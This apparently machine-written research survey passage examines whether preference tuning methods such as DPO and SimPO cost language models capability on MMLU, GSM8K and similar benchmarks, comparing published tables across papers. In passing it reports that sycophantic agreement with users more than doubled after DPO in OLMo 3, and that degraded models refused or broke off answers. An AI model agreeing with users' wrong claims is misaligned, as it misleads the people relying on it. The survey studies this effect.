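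That is reassuring about large, general losses but less informative about small or local ones. A nine-point fall on one exam out of thirty would lower the average by only 0.3 points, and a gain elsewhere could cancel it. The baseline is also the pretrained model, so the comparison can't separate the effects of RLHF and SFT.

OpenAI's MMLU score for GPT-4, 86.4%, doesn't show the effect of preference tuning because OpenAI ran MMLU on the pretrained model. The table of ten models discussed earlier lists this score beside an MT-Bench score of 8.99, which belongs to the chat model. The row therefore most likely pairs a knowledge score from one checkpoint with a style score from another. Reading it as the profile of a single model means assuming that preference tuning did not lower the MMLU score.

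OpenAI also used part of MMLU to compare the two checkpoints' calibration. The pretrained model was well calibrated, meaning that when it gave an option a probability of 80%, that option was right about 80% of the time. After post-training, the probabilities matched the results much less closely.

Calibration can get worse without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model gives the four options 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, and is right on half of all such questions. If training squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, the top option rises to about 74%. The model still picks the same option and is still right half the time, so its MMLU score stays the same, but it is now overconfident. Its probabilities are less useful for deciding which answers to check, and an accuracy score doesn't measure that loss.

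GPT-4 is also an old model, and its developers trained it with the older method of SFT and RLHF. Recent recipes have more stages, in various orders, and some developers publish scores for each stage.

### Open models with scores for every stage

A common sequence in open models is SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer and preferences play no part. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes this order for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI. Other developers put preference tuning last, after reinforcement learning. Comparing the finished model with the SFT model would then mix the effects of the two stages, and separating them requires a score taken between the stages.

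*EngGPT2* (2026) reports scores for an open model before and after preference tuning. The tuning used APO (anchored preference optimisation), a relative of DPO. MMLU-Redux is a subset of MMLU that annotators checked for errors, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Checkpoint | MMLU-Redux (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | AIME 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 66.8 | 50.4 | 47 |
| After SFT | 73.2 | 50.7 | 53 |
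| After preference tuning | 75.5 | 57.3 | 70 |

The table shows no capability cost from preference tuning. Compared with the SFT checkpoint, the preference-tuned model scored 2.3 points higher on MMLU-Redux, 6.6 higher on MMLU-Pro and 17 higher on AIME, so preference tuning in this recipe improved more than the style of answers.

The pattern suggests better reasoning more than added knowledge. The gain is smallest on MMLU-Redux, larger on MMLU-Pro, whose questions require more reasoning, and largest on competition mathematics (AIME). If so, the model could have forgotten some facts while its total score still rose. It is also unclear how reliable the gains are, because the table has no error bars and AIME has only 30 problems, so the jump from 53% to 70% is five more correct answers. The developers chose these three tests as representative, but none is a preference benchmark, so the results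 don't show how much preference scores improved.

Tables like this are also likely to show good figures because developers can try several settings for a stage and continue from the checkpoint they like best. If one run loses three points on MMLU and another loses none, the second is more likely to become the released model. The published difference then describes a successful run of a real recipe at full scale, which is what a user of that model needs to know, but it is a poor estimate of how the same method would affect a model whose developer never looked at MMLU.

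*Apertus 1.5* (2026), on a family of open models from Switzerland, reports scores for two models after each of four training stages: SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, and SDPO, which trains the model towards a written charter. Each stage starts from the previous checkpoint, so the difference between consecutive scores is the effect of one stage, given the earlier ones. SDPO changed the charter score by 9.9 points, the AlpacaEval score by 10.0, and other benchmark scores by no more than a few points.

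A change of "a few points" may be small for a developer choosing a recipe. But Feuer and colleagues measured drops in world knowledge of between one and two points in Llama-3-8B after DPO, so a change of a few points is large enough to include the whole effect a researcher is looking for.

The Apertus stages also changed the length of answers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning shortened the average answer on three chat benchmarks from 367 to 253 tokens, and DPO then lengthened it to 495. Because judges tend to prefer long answers, anyone comparing a preference gain at the DPO stage with a change in MMLU would first need to check whether longer answers explain the gain.

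MMLU is still in use. The Apertus developers report it for released models in the 8-billion-parameter class, alongside a multilingual version, MMLU-Pro and length-controlled AlpacaEval. They turned off step-by-step thinking in every model.

*Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe with eight stages. It starts with SFT, followed by three stages of reinforcement learning (for reasoning, coding and following instructions) and three stages of training in tool use. RLHF comes last and shapes answers that no program can check. The summary table has one row per checkpoint and reports how each stage changed scores on the benchmarks that stage targets, so the tests change from row to row. This is a sensible way to find out if a stage worked, but detecting a loss of capability from RLHF would require running the same knowledge test immediately before and after that stage, even though RLHF was never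 meant to improve the score on it.

Open checkpoints let other researchers run tests that a developer's table leaves out. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, for example, measures sycophantic agreement, the tendency to agree with what a user says, at each training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. The rate more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the later reinforcement learning. A model can answer a multiple-choice question correctly and still agree with a user who asserts a wrong answer, so a stable MMLU score would not rule out this kind of harm.

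The same work examines the sources of OLMo 3's preference data. One part consists of 125,000 pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and a much weaker model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The stronger model's answer counted as the better one without any person or judge comparing the two. In another part, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophantic agreement than training on the strong-against-weak pairs alone, so the choice of data changed the side effects within a single DPO stage.

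Pairs of the first kind also make knowledge harder to measure. The preferred answers come from a model more than four times the size of the one being trained, and presumably reflect more knowledge. DPO on such pairs may pass on some of the larger model's knowledge or reasoning while damaging other abilities. Comparing MMLU scores from before and after the stage shows only the net effect. If the score rose, the developer would know that the stage was worth running as judged by that test, but not how much ability the model had lost.

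## Comparisons of preference-tuning methods from one starting model

Researchers who propose a new preference-tuning method usually take one SFT checkpoint, tune separate copies with the new method, DPO and several competing methods, and run the same tests on every copy. They report preference benchmarks first, and many add a table of capability tests that includes MMLU. In the largest such table, MMLU scores typically change by about half a point, more often down than up, while school mathematics scores change by about ten times as much. Some of the tables probably describe the same models, so they are less independent than they appear.

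### What the tables compare

The capability tests usually come from an early version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. Alongside MMLU, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA, it had ARC (school science questions), WinoGrande (choosing which of two nouns fits a gap in a sentence) and GSM8K (school mathematics word problems). Only GSM8K requires the model to write out an answer; the other five use log-probability scoring.

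When preference-tuning methods share a starting checkpoint and preference data, the difference between the SFT and DPO rows estimates how much DPO reduces capability. Comparing the DPO row with the new method's row gives an estimate of how much the choice of method matters.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, set the pattern that later papers followed. Their method drops the frozen reference model and rewards an answer by its average log-probability per token:

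$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\tfrac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \tfrac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \delta\Big)\Big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\delta$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should win. $\beta$ now only scales the reward, and nothing in the loss pulls the model back towards its starting checkpoint. SimPO is therefore a useful test of whether that pull protects a model's knowledge. Meng and colleagues rely instead on a low learning rate, varied training prompts and the models' resistance to forgetting.

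Three later methods keep the reference model and change how DPO uses the preference pairs:

- FocalPO, from Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, gives less weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.
- Selective DPO, from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, discards the half of the pairs that prove hardest to learn. Six helper models, each trained on half of the data, estimate the difficulty.
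- LSC-DPO, from Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, adjusts $\beta$ during training. The DPO loss flattens as the gap between the two answers grows, so the method lowers $\beta$ when the scaled gap is above a target and raises it when the gap is below.

### MMLU beside the preference gain

The next table gives MMLU accuracy and length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates, each in the order SFT, DPO, new method. For the models marked "Instruct", the "SFT" score comes from a finished chat model from Meta or Mistral AI. Dashes mark scores that the papers do not give as numbers.

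| New method | Model | MMLU (%) | AlpacaEval 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Mistral-7B | 60.10, 58.48, 59.21 | 8.4, 15.1, 21.5 |
| SimPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 60.40, 60.53, 60.53 | 17.1, 26.8, 32.1 |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B | 64.88, 64.31, 64.00 | 6.2, 18.2, 22.0 |
| SimPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 67.06, 66.88, 65.63 | 26.0, 40.3, 44.7 |
| FocalPO | Mistral-7B | 59.7, 57.4, 59.6 | –, 20.6, 22.5 |
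| FocalPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.7, 66.1, 66.1 | –, 48.2, 54.7 |
| Selective DPO | Mistral-7B | 59.77, 57.38, 59.34 | 8.4, 15.1, 27.1 |
| Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B | 63.79, 63.47, 63.99 | 6.2, 18.2, 24.9 |
| Selective DPO | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.86, 74.06, 74.05 | – |
| Selective DPO | Gemma-2-9B | 70.82, 71.17, 70.88 | – |
| LSC-DPO | Llama-3-8B | 62.54, 63.15, 63.02 | 6.8, 19.2, 22.7 |
| LSC-DPO | Qwen3-8B | 75.99, 76.54, 76.50 | 8.5, 17.2, 22.1 |

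DPO raised the win rate by 7 to 14 points, and the new methods raised it by 13 to 19. MMLU scores changed by −2.4 to +0.6 points under DPO and by −1.4 to +0.5 under the new methods, so larger preference gains did not come with larger MMLU losses. On Mistral-7B, all three new methods beat DPO on AlpacaEval and kept more of the MMLU score.

SimPO did not make models collapse, even though it has no reference model to keep them close to the starting checkpoint. It lowered MMLU scores more than DPO did on both Llama models, less on Mistral-7B, and not at all on Mistral-7B-Instruct. With a small learning rate and a single pass over the data, a reference model apparently does little to prevent a drop in MMLU.

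Meng and colleagues ran nine methods on each of four starting models, which gives 36 before-and-after comparisons. MMLU scores fell in 25 of them. The median change was −0.45 points, and 32 of the changes were smaller than one point. The largest fall, 2.7 points, came from running RRHF, an older ranking method, on Mistral-7B.

The largest rise, 3.1 points, came from ORPO on the same model, but it probably isn't a gain from preference tuning. ORPO combines SFT and preference tuning in one loss, so it can start from the pretrained model. Gao and colleagues also tested the pretrained Mistral-7B, which scored 2.7 points above its SFT checkpoint. If the ORPO model never went through the separate SFT stage, much of its advantage comes from avoiding that drop.

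In that test, SFT lowered the scores of both models more than DPO did afterwards, by 2.7 points against 2.4 for Mistral-7B and 1.4 against 0.3 for Llama-3-8B. Measuring from the pretrained checkpoint would therefore have overstated the loss from preference tuning in these models, and the same mistake would have hidden the loss in Vicuna, discussed earlier.

Qu and colleagues report the most favourable results. They applied 11 methods to each of two models, and MMLU rose in 17 of the 22 cases. The largest fall was 1.0 points and the largest rise was 0.6. They conclude that LSC-DPO causes no consistent degradation relative to SFT, and their figures support this.

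Their Llama-3 result depends on a low starting point. Their SFT checkpoint scored 62.5% on MMLU, whereas the one in Gao and colleagues' test scored 63.8%. After DPO, the two models were 0.3 points apart. Preference tuning may have recovered some of what a weaker SFT stage had lost, although differences in testing could also explain part of the gap.

The preference gains are less reliable than the MMLU scores. With the original judge, an early GPT-4 Turbo, Meng and colleagues' Llama-3-8B models scored 3.3 on Arena-Hard after SFT, 15.9 after DPO and 23.4 after SimPO. OpenAI has since retired that judge. When Qu and colleagues re-evaluated the released models on the same benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the DPO model (16.3) and the SimPO model (20.1) both scored below the SFT model (26.4). Qu and colleagues warn that scores from the two judges may not be comparable, but the reversal means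 a claim such as "20 points of preference for one point of MMLU" holds only for a particular judge.

### Mathematics moves much further

In the same 36 comparisons by Meng and colleagues, GSM8K scores fell in 29 and rose in 7. The median absolute change was 5.1 points, compared with 0.5 on MMLU. GSM8K has only about 1,300 questions, so chance affects its scores more than MMLU scores, but not ten times more.

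| Starting model | GSM8K after SFT | After DPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 |

A small loss of accuracy can lower a model's score more on written solutions than on four-option multiple-choice questions. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 90% of the time. It then solves 59% of such problems. If its accuracy per step drops five points to 85%, it solves 44%, a drop of fifteen points.

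Meng and colleagues suggest that the training objective is another cause. DPO's loss can fall without the preferred answer becoming more probable, which matters most when one token separates a right answer from a wrong one, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5". They cite earlier work in which adding an SFT loss on the preferred answers prevented the damage, and they think ORPO's built-in SFT loss explains why the ORPO model mostly kept its mathematics score.

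Selective DPO had the largest fall among the newer methods. On Mistral-7B, GSM8K dropped from 40.7% to 14.5%, while MMLU lost 0.4 points. Gao and colleagues found that mathematics problems are often among the hard pairs that their method discards. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, GSM8K recovered to 28.6%. They also found that the model often gave the right number in a conversational style that the marking program rejected, so the 26-point fall is partly due to a change in answer format.

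Other models improved on GSM8K. Scores rose slightly after DPO on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and Qu and colleagues found rises of 5.8 points on Llama-3-8B and 2.3 on Qwen3-8B. ORPO, another method in their comparison, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points on GSM8K but only 0.2 on MMLU. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept its mathematical ability.

By contrast, Meng and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO raised TruthfulQA scores by 7 to 14 points on three of the four starting models and barely changed them on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They suspect that the preference data favors truthful answers. SimPO lowered Llama-3-8B's GSM8K score by 14.8 points and its MMLU score by 0.9, but the TruthfulQA gain helped raise the six-test average by 1.1.

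Liu and colleagues also saw MMLU and GSM8K scores fall, and argue that such tests are somewhat unrelated to the goals of alignment. That is a fair description of what the training aims at, but the losses matter just as much to someone who uses the tuned model for mathematics.

### Do several papers describe the same DPO model?

Three papers report Mistral-7B scores for SFT, DPO and SimPO. The table gives MMLU first and TruthfulQA second.

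| Paper's own method | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 60.10, 40.35 | 58.48, 53.06 | 59.21, 50.68 |
| Selective DPO | 59.77, 43.05 | 57.38, 53.11 | 58.43, 50.82 |
| FocalPO | 59.7, 43.0 | 57.4, 53.1 | 58.4, 50.8 |

The last two rows agree to within rounding. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also reports close scores. An SFT model that scores 59.77% on MMLU scores 57.57% after DPO and 58.49% after SimPO.

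Shared models explain part of this agreement. Gao and colleagues name the same public SFT checkpoint as Liu and colleagues, who also link to the SimPO model that Meng's team released. The source of the DPO model is less clear. Gao and colleagues plot results from Meng's released DPO models elsewhere in their paper, so they may well have used one in this table. Liu and colleagues give training settings for DPO and don't link to a DPO model, which suggests that they trained their own.

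Liu and colleagues' preference scores support that reading. They report an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 20.6% for the DPO model, compared with 15.1% in Meng and colleagues' paper, while the released SimPO model scores 21.5% in both papers. The standard error is about one point, so the DPO model behind Liu and colleagues' preference score is probably not Meng's, though they could have run the capability tests on a different DPO model.

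Nearly equal capability scores don't prove that two papers used the same model file, because separate training runs with the same recipe can apparently produce similar scores. Qu and colleagues trained their own Llama-3-8B with DPO on the same kind of data as Meng, and its TruthfulQA score came within 0.4 points of Meng's.

The matching figures of 57.4% are not independent evidence about preference tuning in general, whether the DPO model is shared or retrained. They come from the same SFT checkpoint and the same preference data, UltraFeedback, a collection of model-written answers judged by GPT-4, so at best they repeat one recipe. If the DPO model is shared and its training run happened to lose more capability than usual, every method compared with it would appear to repair a loss.

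Reusing released models can make the before-and-after comparison invalid. Meng and colleagues trained their own SFT checkpoint for Mistral, and its TruthfulQA score is 2.7 points lower than that of the public checkpoint used in the other two papers. The released SimPO model, and any DPO model from the same release, started from Meng's checkpoint, so subtracting their scores from the public checkpoint's score doesn't measure the change from their actual starting point.

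The Llama-3-8B scores make this mismatch more plausible. For that model, Gao and colleagues did use Meng's SFT checkpoint, and they measured MMLU scores 1.1 points lower than Meng's for SFT and 0.8 lower for DPO. On Mistral, their DPO score was 1.1 points lower but their SFT score was only 0.3 lower, as one would expect if the SFT score came from a slightly better model. If so, the 2.4-point DPO loss in their table is too high, and Meng's figure of 1.6 is the better estimate.

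The test set-up also changes scores when the model is certainly the same. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further tuning, scores 67.1% on MMLU in Meng and colleagues' table and 65.7% in Liu and colleagues'. On GSM8K it scores 68.7% in the first and 75.7% in the second. The 1.4-point MMLU difference is larger than most of the capability losses in these papers, so scores should be compared only within one table.

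Even that precaution may not be enough for GSM8K. DPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score from 46.3% to 38.7% in Meng's table but raised it from 50.6% to 54.8% in Gao's. The two DPO models are very likely the same, because their TruthfulQA scores differ by only 0.03 points. If so, the apparent effect of preference tuning on mathematics changed from a loss to a gain because the researchers ran the test differently.

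### Other starting points and other data

Nearly all the results so far start from a model that already follows instructions, and use prompts from UltraFeedback. In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks, starting from an SFT model, a pretrained model without SFT, and an instruction-tuned model without a further SFT stage. They found improvements in mathematics, unlike most of Meng and colleagues' comparisons, but only limited improvements in complex reasoning. Starting from an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. The methods often came close to their best performance with only part of the training data.

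*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) covers more combinations, with over 300 experiments on four 7-billion-parameter models. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, and QLoRA, a version that needs less memory. They applied either SFT or DPO directly to the chosen model, so the correct baseline for DPO is the untuned model.

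Two datasets supplied the preferences, each with a part about helpfulness and a part about harmlessness. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection, many of the "harmless" answers simply decline to respond. BeaverTails has more informative safe answers. These are the MMLU scores after DPO with QLoRA:

| Preference data | Mistral-7B (%) | Mistral-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 59.0 | 53.5 |
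| BeaverTails, helpful | 59.4 | 53.5 |
| BeaverTails, harmless | 59.0 | 52.9 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful | 58.3 | 53.0 |
| HH-RLHF, harmless | 48.4 | 52.7 |

Seven of the eight tuned models stayed within a point of their baseline MMLU scores. The eighth, pretrained Mistral-7B tuned on HH-RLHF's harmless answers, lost 10.6 points. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 39.5% to 14.9%. The instruction-tuned Mistral lost only 0.8 points on MMLU when tuned on the same data, so the large drop came from the combination of model and data. The researchers attribute it to overfitting and recommend instruction-tuning a model before applying DPO.

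A preference benchmark would have revealed this failure. The damaged model's answers beat GPT-4's on only 0.5% of AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 3.1% for the same model tuned on HH-RLHF's helpful answers.

The study ran every experiment with five random seeds, more than the other papers here, but its tables give one number per setting, with no spread. It also gives the size of MMLU as 56,168 samples, which is 14,042 questions times four options, presumably because the testing software scores each option separately. The error in an MMLU score depends on the number of questions, not the number of option scores.

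### How far the results generalise

For a model of 7 to 9 billion parameters, one pass over UltraFeedback-style data with a modern method usually changes MMLU by less than one point. The largest well-supported MMLU drop from DPO in these papers is about 1.6 points, on Mistral-7B. Scores did not fall under DPO for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, which suggests that the starting model matters at least as much as the choice among current methods. Most tables lack error bars, so a difference of a few tenths of a point between two methods is weak evidence that either preserves MMLU better.

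These comparisons don't cover larger models, long training runs, or preference data from specialised fields. The researchers also chose their training settings carefully. Meng and colleagues searched over learning rates for every method, because the learning rate strongly affected benchmark scores and the best value differed between methods. Someone who uses the same method but trains more aggressively may see a larger drop in capability.

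Newer papers are also changing the tests. *GAW-PO* (2026) still tunes every method from one SFT checkpoint, but it reports results over three runs with different seeds and lets the model reason step by step before answering MMLU questions. Allowing this reasoning brings the test closer to how people use such models, but it also mixes recall with reasoning. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) replaces MMLU with MMLU-Pro and summarises six tests by each method's average rank. On an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, its own method has an average rank of 2.50, compared with 3.67 for SimPO and 6.33 for DPO. Ranks make it easier to choose among methods, but the best-ranked method can still have lost ability relative to the SFT checkpoint.

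## Experiments that vary the strength and the data of preference tuning

The method comparisons mostly used one recipe per method, with settings the researchers had chosen to work well. Finding which part of preference tuning causes a capability loss requires changing one setting at a time, such as the length of training or the amount of data, and measuring both preference and capability scores. In such experiments, the capability loss generally grows as training moves the model further from its starting checkpoint, while much of the preference gain often comes early in training. Few of them report MMLU separately.

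### The cost along a single training run

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured capability loss during training. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on shared ChatGPT conversations and used the resulting SFT checkpoint as the baseline. Their main tuning method was rejection sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest.

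Lin and colleagues used SQuAD and DROP for reading, French-to-English translation, and a "common sense" group of ARC, RACE (school reading exams) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). As the reward rose over ten rounds, the reading and translation scores kept falling. The common-sense scores rose at first and fell later, so a short run and a long run of the same recipe could lead to opposite conclusions about the same test. Lin and colleagues did not test MMLU, but it is multiple-choice like the common-sense group and might follow a similar course.

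Their measure of benefit is also imperfect because the reward comes from a reward model, and the training selects answers that a reward model scores highly. Late in training, the reward may therefore keep rising after people would have stopped seeing any improvement.

### Averaging the weights before and after

Lin and colleagues then compared ways of reducing the cost. They tried stopping early, penalising changes in the parameters, penalising changes in the output probabilities, and LoRA. Each reduced the cost and gave up some reward. The best trade-off in nearly every comparison came from a simpler method, which takes the parameters before tuning, $\theta_0$, and after tuning, $\theta$, and averages them:

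$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta.$$

Even OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT, which mixes pretraining text into the tuning, outperformed model averaging only on reading tasks. Lin and colleagues replayed up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. That is only 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens in OpenLLaMA's pretraining data, so the replayed text may barely cover many abilities.

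They recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, which keeps a fifth of the change from tuning, and they report no loss of reward at this value. A refined version uses different ratios for the lower, middle and upper layers. They applied it to Zephyr-7B-β, a Mistral model tuned with DPO. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and the translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. The rise in win rate is small enough to be chance on 805 prompts, but there is no sign that averaging hurt performance. The comparison leaves out the SFT model's scores, so we can't tell how much of the damage from DPO the averaging repaired.

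Lin and colleagues argue that the average of two models is better than a compromise between them because the models rely on partly different features of the text, which seldom fail together. They also argue that combining the models helps most where two tasks need similar features. This should be especially true in the lowest layers, which handle basic properties such as word meaning. When they averaged only those layers, the reward and the test scores both improved.

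Averaging needs no further training, so anyone with both checkpoints can make a series of blends, run MMLU and a preference benchmark on each, and see how much one score falls as the other rises.

### Why DPO keeps moving the model

The gradient of the DPO loss, the quantity that sets the direction and size of each training update, explains why the strength of training matters. Kim and colleagues write it as a weight times a direction:

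$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma(-\beta m)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big)}_{\text{direction}}\Big].$$

Here $m = h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ is the gap between the two log-ratios defined earlier, which measures how far training has already shifted the model towards the preferred answer. An update in the given direction makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The weight determines how much this pair still contributes to the update.

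At the first step the model is identical to its starting checkpoint, so $m = 0$ and every pair has a weight of one half. This holds even for a pair that the starting checkpoint already ranks correctly by a wide margin, because $m$ measures only the change since training began. The model learns little from such a pair, but its parameters move as readily as they do for any other pair.

The weight shrinks as $m$ grows, and it shrinks faster when $\beta$ is larger. It falls to 0.1 when $m$ reaches about 4.4 with $\beta = 0.5$, 22 with $\beta = 0.1$, and 220 with $\beta = 0.01$. At the smallest value, the pairs in effect keep contributing to the gradient, so the model keeps drifting until training ends. The factor $\beta$ in front of the formula makes the gradient smaller when $\beta$ is small, but optimisers of the widely used Adam family rescale each update and largely undo this.

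Length enters through the direction. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so long answers contribute more terms. Kim and colleagues split the gap accordingly:

$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell.$$

$\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ are the average per-token log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, and $\bar r$ is their mean. $\Delta\ell$ is the difference between the answers' lengths, and $\bar\ell$ is their average. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. Then $m = 0.02 \times 200 = 4$. The loss falls even though the model has only learned to make both kinds of text more likely, and has learned nothing about which answer is better.

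### Sweeps over β and the number of epochs

The gradient suggests that combining a small $\beta$ with many passes over the data should reduce capability. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025) tests that combination along with milder ones. Najafi and Fyshe trained models of 135 million, 360 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters for five epochs (passes over the data) at $\beta$ values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.5. They used DPO, SimPO and their own method, MMPO, which combines a DPO-like term with one that raises the probability of both answers but raises that of the preferred answer more. The preference data came mainly from UltraFeedback.

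For each checkpoint, they plot average accuracy on ten tasks, including MMLU, and a length-controlled win rate against the SFT model that the run started from. The win rate uses AlpacaEval 2's prompts and is averaged over two judge models. A win rate of 50% means no improvement over the SFT model. The table gives their DPO results for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy and the one with the highest win rate.

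| Model size | Best accuracy (%) | Its win rate (%) | Best win rate (%) | Its accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 33.05 | 6.21 | 16.29 | 32.79 |
| 360 million | 36.62 | 57.06 | 71.80 | 35.00 |
| 1 billion | 47.67 | 46.57 | 51.45 | 43.74 |
| 8 billion | 59.19 | 64.01 | 64.53 | 57.40 |

In the 8-billion-parameter model, going from the most accurate checkpoint to the most preferred one raised the win rate by half a point, which is well within chance, and lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. In the 360-million-parameter model, the same change raised the win rate by almost 15 points and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Each result is the best of many checkpoints and so partly due to luck, but luck can't explain such a large difference in win-rate gains for similar losses in accuracy.

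DPO was sensitive to $\beta$, and sometimes both scores got worse. On the 1-billion-parameter model with $\beta = 0.01$, its win rate fell from about 45% to 12% during training. With the same $\beta$, the 360-million-parameter model reached 71.8% after one epoch but fell to 53.2% after five.

The way Najafi and Fyshe chose their settings probably contributed. They picked the learning rate, which scales each update, and other settings by how often the model ranked held-out pairs correctly, but a model can learn to rank other models' answers while its own get worse. This criterion favoured the smallest $\beta$ for every model. For DPO, it also favoured a learning rate ten times as high on the 135-million-parameter model as on the 360-million-parameter one. No DPO checkpoint of the smaller model won more than about 16% of comparisons with its own starting checkpoint.

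MMPO was much less sensitive to $\beta$ than DPO. Najafi and Fyshe also conclude that MMPO preserves general abilities better, and the results for their smallest model support this most strongly. At 8 billion parameters, DPO had both higher accuracy and a higher win rate. MMPO's most accurate checkpoint at that size had 56.4% accuracy and a 57.1% win rate. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model using LoRA, with a learning rate ten times as high for MMPO as for DPO, so the two methods differed in more than their loss.

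The experiment is weak evidence about MMLU. The paper reports MMLU only within the ten-task average, and its tables omit the starting checkpoints, so they only allow comparisons between tuned models, and the full loss of capability from tuning is unknown. The smallest models may also have scored near chance on MMLU.

Two other sweeps of $\beta$ gave similar results. Kim and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.5 and found that smaller ones generally favoured preference learning while larger ones protected general capabilities. Lin and colleagues varied the KL penalty in classic RLHF and found that a stronger penalty reduced forgetting, though less efficiently than weight averaging did. Weakening the penalty raised the final reward until the coefficient reached 0.05. Below that, training collapsed before it reached the highest reward, and the model suddenly refused to answer or broke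 off mid-sentence. They saw this pattern across more than 20 runs.

### Less data, or better-chosen data

Kim and colleagues kept the training recipe fixed and changed the preference pairs. They ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, using the helpful and harmless parts separately, each with a little over 40,000 pairs. The recipe was fairly aggressive, with three epochs, $\beta = 0.1$, and a learning rate five times the one Lin and colleagues chose for DPO. They measured general capability as the average of MMLU, IFEval (instruction following), ARC, HumanEval and GSM8K.

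The paper that introduces BALIGN, a method for selecting preference pairs, compares training on all pairs with training on a random 5% and on the 5% that BALIGN selects. BALIGN ranks pairs by a risk score and keeps those with the lowest scores. The score rises when the starting checkpoint already strongly favors either answer, when the two answers differ greatly in length, and when the text shares many words with the capability tests. The appendix reports MMLU scores separately, and before tuning these were 68.78% for Llama and 73.49% for Qwen.

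| Model and data | Pairs used | Preference gain | Loss on five-test average | Loss on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, harmless | all | 8.67 | 5.42 | 3.12 |
| Llama, harmless | random 5% | 7.00 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Llama, harmless | BALIGN 5% | 10.82 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Llama, helpful | all | 3.76 | 5.35 | 2.56 |
| Llama, helpful | random 5% | 3.16 | 2.09 | 0.56 |
| Llama, helpful | BALIGN 5% | 4.61 | 0.86 | 0.32 |
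| Qwen, harmless | all | 8.06 | 1.49 | 0.49 |
| Qwen, harmless | random 5% | 3.46 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, harmless | BALIGN 5% | 8.37 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Qwen, helpful | all | 3.33 | 2.31 | 0.47 |
| Qwen, helpful | random 5% | 1.92 | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| Qwen, helpful | BALIGN 5% | 3.39 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

For Llama on the harmless data, training on a random twentieth of the pairs produced four-fifths of the preference gain from training on all of them, with a fifth of the capability loss. Selecting the pairs with BALIGN reduced the capability loss by only another 0.15 points, so about 97% of BALIGN's reduction came from training on less data. The selection had a larger effect on the preference gain, raising it from 7.0 to 10.8.

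With Qwen, by contrast, cutting the data at random roughly halved both the capability loss and the preference gain, so using less data did not improve the trade-off. Selecting the pairs with BALIGN restored the gain and further reduced the loss across the five tests, but both Qwen models lost slightly more on MMLU with BALIGN than with the random pairs. These MMLU differences are a few tenths of a point and appear to come from one run each, which is too little evidence to favour either selection.

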